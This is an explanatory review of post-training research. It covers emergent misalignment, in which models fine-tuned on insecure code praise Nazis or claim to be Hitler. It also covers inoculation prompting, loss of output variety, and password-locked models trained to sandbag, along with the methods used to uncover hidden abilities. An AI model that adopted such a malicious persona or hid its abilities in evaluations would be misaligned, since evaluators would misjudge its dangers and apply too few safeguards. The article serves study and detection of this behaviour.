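Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the bias. One ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mixture also weakened the false facts that the training was meant to teach. This experiment did not include emergently misaligned models, so it doesn't show that their bad character is the same kind of bias.

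The bias could explain why emergent misalignment reaches unrelated questions, since the training data contains no ordinary conversations that would teach the model to keep its new behaviour to programming. But a bias towards insecure code would not by itself make a model praise Nazis, and it doesn't explain why the result is so different when the user asks for the same code for a class. The persona account explains both. The two accounts are compatible, because the persona determines what the model says and the lack of ordinary conversations in the data lets that behaviour spread beyond programming.

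A broad change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work which found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment. The earlier work argued that general misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower training loss, than misalignment limited to the task.

### When the changed character appears

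Dubiński and colleagues mixed helpful chat answers into the insecure code used to train emergently misaligned models. They then asked the eight questions both on their own and with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with the original experiment in the first row.

| Training | Model | Plain question | With a cue |
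|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20 | 65 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

When chat made up only 10% of the fine-tuning data, misaligned answers to plain questions almost disappeared. The model had apparently learned to use the assistant's character for ordinary chat and the malicious one for text that looked like code. When prompts looked like code, its bad answers still covered many unrelated subjects, so the malicious character was as broad as before.

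In the last row, the model trained on requested insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, at 0.3%, so the legitimate request used in the original control protected GPT-4o better than the other model.

Researchers can use a model's internal features to detect changes that they would miss by asking it plain questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment.

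Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They compared the original model's activations on 822 user prompts with its average activation on the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the advice in the training data as short computer functions with the same content cut the resulting misalignment by about half.

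The claim that every misaligned model has the same internal direction for misalignment is also disputed. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. Different datasets may strengthen different bad characters that use some of the same components.

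### Inoculation prompting

In the class control, the prompt gives an innocent reason for the bad answer. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use the same idea as a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In the training data, they add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model.

The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. In a second run, every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without that instruction, this model answered in English, often still in capitals. The training answers were the same in both runs, so the added instruction determined which habit became part of the model's default behaviour.

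The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code and two other datasets showed almost no broad misalignment when the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the training examples and was removed after training. They still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses how much of an answer the instruction explains as

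$$A = \log \frac{P(y \mid x \text{ with the instruction})}{P(y \mid x \text{ without it})}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model, before this training, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose this probability is 1 in 1,000 by default and 1 in 2 with the instruction. To make the answer nearly certain, training has to raise its log-probability by 6.9 without the instruction but by only 0.7 with it, because the instruction itself adds 6.2.

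The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that described the model as writing code with subtle errors protected it, but a similar one that did not mention errors had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against speaking Spanish. The effect was weaker in an equivalent test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

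Inoculation often makes the trait conditional instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then, after training, replaced that instruction with harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Misaligned answers returned, although the same harmless prompts did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

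In a more extreme case, they trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this largely suppressed the claim when there was no system prompt. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the claim back in many answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue and also found that negating the instruction often still triggered the bad behaviour. The models seem to respond partly to the words themselves, much as "chicken" became a cue for reasoning because of the text it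 appeared beside in training.

The side effect is smaller when a model trains on its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when the instruction was restored after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. This may be why inoculation has worked well in reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production training environments.

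### Predicting how far a trait spreads

If developers could predict the broad effect of fine-tuning from its narrow effect, they would not have to test every possible subject. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make this prediction in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They also ran similar experiments with flattery.

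Across many training settings, the two rates followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The rate on the trained subject is $p_{\text{in}}$ and the rate on the other subject is $p_{\text{out}}$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

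For unsafe medical advice and do-it-yourself questions, one line explained 97% of the variation across all five models. Such lines were less accurate for models left out of the fit, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery across all pairs of subjects. The rule is therefore useful but less universal than the pooled result suggests. It also covers only transfer from one kind of advice to another, which is a smaller step than from Python code to praise for Nazis.

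Common ways of limiting a fine-tune, such as training a small adapter or penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less on the trained subject. Training only three consecutive layers did change the slope. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 after training the first three layers and 0.37 after training the last three.

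Suppose the version with early layers trained and the version with late layers trained both give unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions and 16% of do-it-yourself questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the equation predicts a do-it-yourself rate of about 36% for the early-layer version and 26% for the late-layer version. For unsafe advice, training late layers produced a lower slope than training early layers in 48 of 50 comparisons. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, which spread almost completely to the other subjects.

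Nobody knows why depth matters. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at the middle layers and did not show the same steady fall in slope. The layers where steering best activates a trait are therefore not necessarily those where training spreads it most.

### How different the changed model is

Emergent misalignment is strongest in how it carries over to other tasks. Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers about code or cars can change what a model says about money, medicine and politics. But even in the original GPT-4o experiment, about 80% of answers to the selected questions were not judged misaligned, and the effect is weaker on prompts that look less like the training data.

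The new character does worse when the prompt changes. If the training data also includes ordinary chat, the character is almost absent unless the prompt contains the right cue. Such a model has two defaults, and seemingly trivial formatting can determine which one a user gets. Telling the model not to adopt the character is not a reliable way to avoid it, since in an inoculated model that instruction can bring the character back.

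Narrow fine-tuning shows little sign of giving models a new way to solve problems. Reasoning models sometimes adopt a bad persona in their written reasoning, which is more than a change of tone, but no experiment here shows them solving tasks they previously could not.

A prompt can also produce harmful answers without any training. Li and colleagues told four models to act evil before any fine-tuning, and their answers to ordinary user prompts averaged 50 on a 100-point scale of harmfulness. The same models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 28. Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of change are fundamentally different, because harm fell with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models but showed no such trend, on average, in the prompted ones. The prompted models varied widely, though. In Gemma, the correlation between harm and distance was +0.69 with the evil prompt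 and −0.84 after fine-tuning. In Olmo, it was −0.66 and −0.65, so at least in that model, this measure does not distinguish a character that came from a prompt from one that came from training.

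## Repetitive answers after post-training, and how much variety prompts bring back

Post-training changes how much a model's answers vary, as well as which character gives them. When asked the same open question many times, a post-trained model gives answers that are much more alike than its base model's. Researchers call this mode collapse, because "mode" is the statistical term for the most common value.

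### Elias, lighthouses and the number 17

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving plain requests such as "Write a story" to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. That name was roughly 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary English novels.

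In Olmo 3's public post-training data, fewer than 4% of the stories contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3% in supervised fine-tuning to 8% in preference tuning and 11% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without those stories, so the link is plausible but unproven.

Random numbers allow a more exact comparison with base models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of every possible reply to a request for a random whole number. In all 15 pairs of models, the post-trained version was further from uniform than its base model. The measure was total variation distance, which is the share of probability on the wrong numbers:

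$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \tfrac{1}{N}\right|.$$

A model that always picks the same number from 1 to 30 scores $1 - 1/30$, or 0.967. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 0.135 as a base model and 0.966 after post-training, when it chose 17 essentially every time. The comparison isn't exact, because only the base models saw two worked examples. The concentration was in the models' own probabilities, and a typical top-p setting added little to it.

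Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same "random" integer every time in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, chose integers almost uniformly in English but always gave the same one in Chinese.

Predictability can be a disadvantage. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had models play rock paper scissors against a program that knew their move probabilities. Per hundred games, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had 15 more losses than wins, and Meta's post-trained version had 50 more losses than wins.

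### Measuring variety of meaning

Counting different words is a poor way to measure variety, because a model's stories can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) scored stories from Olmo 3 before and after its Think post-training. The score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

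Semantic entropy avoids this problem. It is the same measure used to pick out the cue "Okay" for Olmo, but calculated over the meanings of answers instead of their final results. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had a judge model describe each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as its location, genre and main character's name. The score is the entropy of each attribute's labels, averaged over all the attributes.

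Suppose a model writes ten stories. Eight take place in a lighthouse, one in a village and one in a city, which gives a location entropy of 0.92 bits. Five of the heroes are called Elias and the other five all have different names, which gives a name entropy of 2.16 bits. The average over these two attributes is 1.54 bits. Ten stories with no location or name in common would score 3.32 bits, and ten with the same location and name would score 0.

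The other common measure turns each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs of answers. Karouzos and colleagues used this method to score how much answers varied in meaning.

### Preference data and narrow examples

Preference tuning may reduce variety because people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if it was more probable under a base model.

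They then worked out what this bias would do in training. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality $r$ plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the base model, and training penalises departures from the base model with strength $\beta$. The best possible trained model is then

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

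When several answers are equally good, training raises the base model's probabilities for them to the power $\gamma$, as power sampling does by design. If a base model chooses between two equally funny jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a $\gamma$ of 5 changes these to 88% and 12%.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the repetitive answers to the penalty itself. It proves that when groups of people disagree, training can give the majority's favourite answer a probability far above its share of support. It proposes changing the penalty so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the original model.

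Preference tuning can't be the only cause, because supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety first. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose answers at stated rates, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the requested rates rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training a Qwen model on trillions of tokens without instructions did not have this effect.

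Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning to the narrow range of its examples. They tested this by training models on sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics afterwards.

### Where three Olmo lines lose their variety

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of variety across Olmo 3's three post-training lines, which all start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

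| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct go through the same three stages with different data. Think first learns from 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on answers from a wider range of sources. This restores some of the lost variety before preference tuning removes more.

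Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when variety disappears, and recommend using more than two teacher models. The advice is sensible, but the lines also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The teachers had also been through post-training, so Think may have inherited some of their repetitiveness.

RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less useful. It solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model rated stories by Think and Instruct above the base model's more than 97% of the time, but rated RL-Zero's above the base model's only about half the time.

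To test whether written reasoning was making the answers alike, Karouzos and colleagues switched it off by prefilling an empty thinking section, then compared only the final answers with and without it. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but variety did not recover. On stories it rose by only 0.05, compared with a loss of 0.34 in post-training. The repetitiveness therefore comes from the trained weights, not the reasoning format.

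Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on the programming test HumanEval, but 57% to 64% remained in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting rules.

As correct answers become less varied, repeated attempts become less useful, similar to the fall in pass@k after reinforcement learning. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's score by 15 points and Think's by 7. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's.

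### Asking for several answers at once

Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes at inference alone cannot solve the problem. Their experiment is too narrow to show this, because they switched off reasoning but did not try prompts that ask for variety.

In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for several answers in one reply, usually five, each with a probability. This produces variety even when the model favours typical replies, because a typical reply to a request for five different jokes contains five different jokes. Users can request more unusual answers by asking for each to have a probability below a limit, such as 0.10.

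One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With ordinary prompting, all three attempts continued with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at a club.

Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a base model in Tulu 3, an open family built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45.4%. After preference tuning, ordinary prompting scored 10.8%, or 23.8% of the base model's score, while Verbalized Sampling reached 66.8% of the base model's score. It therefore recovered about 56% of the variety lost in post-training, though this result covers only one task and one model family.

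In Verbalized Sampling, asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting averaged 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on simple questions with many answers, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

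Jang and colleagues found a similar difference between giving one answer and describing many. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step instructions, produced answers far from the requested rates, with average distances of 0.43 to 0.52. Asking for a list of examples or for the probabilities reduced the distance to 0.03.

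In that test, the prompt stated the rates, so the model only had to repeat them. A test with 100 opinion-survey questions is more convincing because the prompt did not include the results. GPT-4o's average distance from the real survey was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, but 0.22 when it was asked once to estimate how the population would answer. The model therefore contained information about the range of opinions that did not show up in its separate answers.

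### Why a large gain can still leave a large gap

Springer and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about prompts. They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". They used an ordinary prompt, a prompt asking the model to brainstorm ideas first, and a request for 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one conversation. Asking for several stories helped, but the post-trained models still had lower semantic entropy than their base models with every method.

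Stories became more varied with model size in base models but generally less varied in post-trained ones. Variety stayed roughly constant with size only when Llama models wrote several stories at once. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that gains from Verbalized Sampling were 1.5 to 2 times as large in larger models as in smaller ones.

These findings are compatible because one measures the gain from a better prompt and the other measures the distance from the base model. Suppose a small model scores 6 for variety with an ordinary prompt and 7 with a better one, and its base model scores 8. A larger model might score 5 and 7, with its base model at 9. The better prompt helps the larger model twice as much but still leaves it twice as far below its base model. Zhang and colleagues based their claim about size on commercial GPT and Gemini models, whose base models they did not test.

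With Verbalized Sampling, Tulu's answers were also still a third less varied than its base model's, so both studies found that prompts recover only some of the lost variety. Springer and colleagues did not test asking the model for probabilities, which might have narrowed the gap further.

Their scores aren't directly comparable either, because Zhang and colleagues measured distances between embeddings of poems, while Springer and colleagues measured the entropy of story labels. Entropy is logarithmic, so a drop from 3 bits to 2 keeps two-thirds of the entropy but is equivalent to going from eight equally common labels to four.

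Some of the base model's variety comes from poor or irrelevant text, so its score isn't necessarily the right target. A prompt that recovers two-thirds of the measured variety may recover more than two-thirds of the variety a reader would want.

### Training models to stay varied

Springer and colleagues' remedy is to train a model's choice of what to write about separately from its skill at writing. During pretraining, they put short tags such as "location: Paris" before each passage, so the model learned to predict a wide range of tags. In post-training, they trained it to write good answers that match given tags, but not to predict the tags. The finished model first writes its own tags and then an answer based on them, and the tests score only the answer.

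With 2.5 billion parameters, the base model had a semantic entropy of 8.56, an ordinary fine-tuned model 6.88 and the tagged model 8.30. The method therefore closed

$$\frac{8.30 - 6.88}{8.56 - 6.88} \approx 85\%$$

of the gap. The same calculation gives 73% for their 0.6-billion-parameter model and 56% for the one with 1 billion. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost unchanged, at 36.4% compared with 35.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

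The gain in variety required both pretraining with tags and having the model write tags before it answered. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model answered without writing tags first, its entropy fell to 7.01. Variety stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when Springer and colleagues left the tags out of pretraining. A developer would therefore need to pretrain a new model to use this method, and these experiments don't show how well it works in a large one.

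In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small post-trained models on several deliberately different answers to each prompt. They also added random noise to the embeddings of special tokens in the input, during both training and use. This is meant to teach the model to treat each draw of noise as a signal to give a different answer.

The table gives their results on WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas from Reddit. Both scores are out of 100, and judge models assigned the quality scores.

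| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, variety | Quality | Llama-3.1-8B, variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

The prompt produced slightly more variety than PRISM's training did, but PRISM's stories scored 8 or 9 points higher for quality. Part of that advantage comes from PRISM's training on other prompts from the same collection. Ordinary fine-tuning on such prompts raised Qwen's quality score to 43.7 but barely changed its variety.

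The noise also added less variety than its intended role suggests. A Qwen model trained on the same varied answers without noise scored 40.1 for variety, only 1.3 points below the full method, but its quality score was 9 points lower. Most of the added variety therefore came from training the model on several different good answers to the same request.

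## Models trained to hide an ability

When a prompt or a short fine-tune fails to improve a model's answers, the model may lack the ability, or the method may be too weak to bring it out. Evaluators usually can't tell which. Some researchers get around this by measuring a model's ability and then training the model to hide it. They can then try elicitation methods on the model and compare each result with the original score.

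Concern about sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's true ability in an evaluation, motivates much of this work. A developer trying to avoid regulation might train a model to do this, or a model might do it because of goals it picked up in training. Companies and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a misleadingly low score could leave the model with too few.

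### A lock with a known password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method for training a model to hide an ability. The method fine-tunes a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a set password, and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way wrote programs about as badly as a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

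In this research, a model counts as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. If a model is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, a better score with the password shows that the model already had the ability, because the password contains no information about how to do the task. Researchers usually test methods of eliciting the ability without the password, and rate each method by how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores it closes.

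Greenblatt and colleagues built these models because researchers knew of few natural cases to study. In one such case, reported in 2022, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### From one demonstration to a few hundred

The researchers password-locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password. On the tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. The correct choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, so each MMLU example provides much less information than a worked solution.

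Poor demonstrations limited how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning could recover, however many there were. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their unlocked scores. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers, which may have understated Claude 3's abilities.

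Even after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, the locked model performed well below its full ability on the bug-explaining task, probably because it could not imitate the demonstrations well. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on every task when the demonstrations came from the same strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

The training also carried over to other subjects. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one branch unlocked the other branches just as well as demonstrations from every branch. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also improved performance on the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks hid less of the model's ability to begin with. Demonstrations from subjects outside the lock's training data were much less effective.

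For cases where nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them, Greenblatt and colleagues used simple forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model wrote 640 answers, they trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining bugs. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever got a problem right. Models trained to produce random tokens when the password was absent did not recover their ability, much like the models in Qu's digit-string experiments that never produced a success to reward.

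### Prompts, steering and a harder lock

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on circuit-broken models. The circuit-broken models had further training that pushes their internal activations away from their normal values whenever the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, prompts brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it. They also found that combining methods helped.

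A later study disputes the result for steering. Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the activation's position along a direction to an exact value:

$$h \leftarrow h + (t - \langle h, v\rangle)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction from the average locked activation to the average unlocked one, and $t$ is the unlocked average's position along it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was 68. As the activation was moved from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0 covers only 29% of the distance, and it recovered about a third of the accuracy gap on average. Steering in the right direction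 can therefore fail because it doesn't push far enough.

Across eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. The comparison favours the edit, because it used a $t$ calculated from activations recorded with the password in the prompt. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%. Fine-tuning requires correct answers but no password, so it remains more useful to an outside evaluator.

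Fine-tuning can also do worse than a prompt. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Mistral models with the same two kinds of lock. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Password-locked, from base model | Password-locked, from post-trained model | Circuit-broken, from base model | Circuit-broken, from post-trained model |
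|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Prompts did best or nearly best on the password-locked models, and ordinary fine-tuning recovered little. One likely reason is that fine-tuning used only a few multiple-choice demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method in the last row succeeded with the same number. Evidently, a few demonstrations can be enough if training changes the right part of the model. This method trained only small adjustments to the outputs of selected attention heads. The researchers chose the heads that lost the most connections to related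 heads when the model underperformed, counting two heads as connected if their activity was strongly correlated.

The studies' results also differ for circuit-broken models. In a version that Le and colleagues built, even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. They also tried their activation edit on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was about 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore make it look as if a damaged model has fully regained an ability when it has not.

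### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights should make it perform worse, so if it performs better, something was probably holding it back. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* to build a test that needs no demonstrations. They added noise at 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of noise, and divided the model's best score by its score without noise.

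This ratio was usually between 1.00 and 1.07 for models answering as well as they could, and ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 for models told to answer badly. It was 5.0 for one password-locked model on GSM8K school word problems and 3.1 for another on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

These ratios depend on the starting score as well as the size of the improvement. A rise from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10, while an equally large rise from 50% to 95% gives 1.9. Picking the best of about 500 noisy versions also produces some improvement by luck, which is probably why most of the honest models had ratios slightly above 1.

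In later tests, noise was much less effective against trained locks. It recovered at most 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, the two password-locked Mistral models scored below 16% with noise, but over 50% with worked examples in the prompt. Noise worked better on models prompted to underperform, raising Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score from 16.5% to 40.7%, though it made GPT-OSS-20B slightly worse. Noise seems to disrupt an instruction more easily than trained behaviour.

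### One demonstration in an auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested elicitation under more realistic conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which one team prepared five models, two of them locked, and another team had to work out which ones were hiding abilities. Both locked models, Cedar and Oak, came from Llama 3.3 70B. Without its password, Cedar performed like a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tests. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles that it had to solve with software tools.

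Prompts did not reliably bring out these abilities. The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar improved less than an honest 8-billion-parameter model, and apparently irrelevant prompts often helped honest models. The prompts that helped also varied from one honest model to another, so the investigators had no baseline for normal improvement.

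When the rules allowed training, the team trained the model under investigation on one transcript per test, in which a Claude model solved a problem that the model had struggled with. They made many passes over the transcript and kept the version of the model that scored best. On every test where they tried this, Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, but in a later analysis, one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

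That is far more than Oak had been hiding, since its password raised the score by only 13 points. The demonstration must also have improved Oak's performance in some other way, so the size of a gain doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Choosing the best version by its score on the test also inflates the gain a little.

Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the small model the investigators used as a trusted reference gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen. An improvement after training can mean that the model was hiding an ability, that it had simply failed to use one, or that it learned something new from the demonstration.

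Training on a different task helped only one of the locked models. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak gained almost nothing on the hacking puzzles from training on other tasks. In Greenblatt and colleagues' work, demonstrations in one subject had worked well for others, but their lock covered all of those subjects. Oak was already performing at full ability on the other tasks, so demonstrations of them did not change the behaviour that limited its hacking score.

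The investigators also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had recovered hidden abilities in some models in earlier work. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the test questions.

They conclude that removing underperformance is easier than proving that a model was hiding something, and recommend that developers train a model on the task they want to measure. This training works best for tasks with clear right answers, where someone can supply a good demonstration. Their game did not include tasks such as open-ended research.

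### A thin layer over an intact ability

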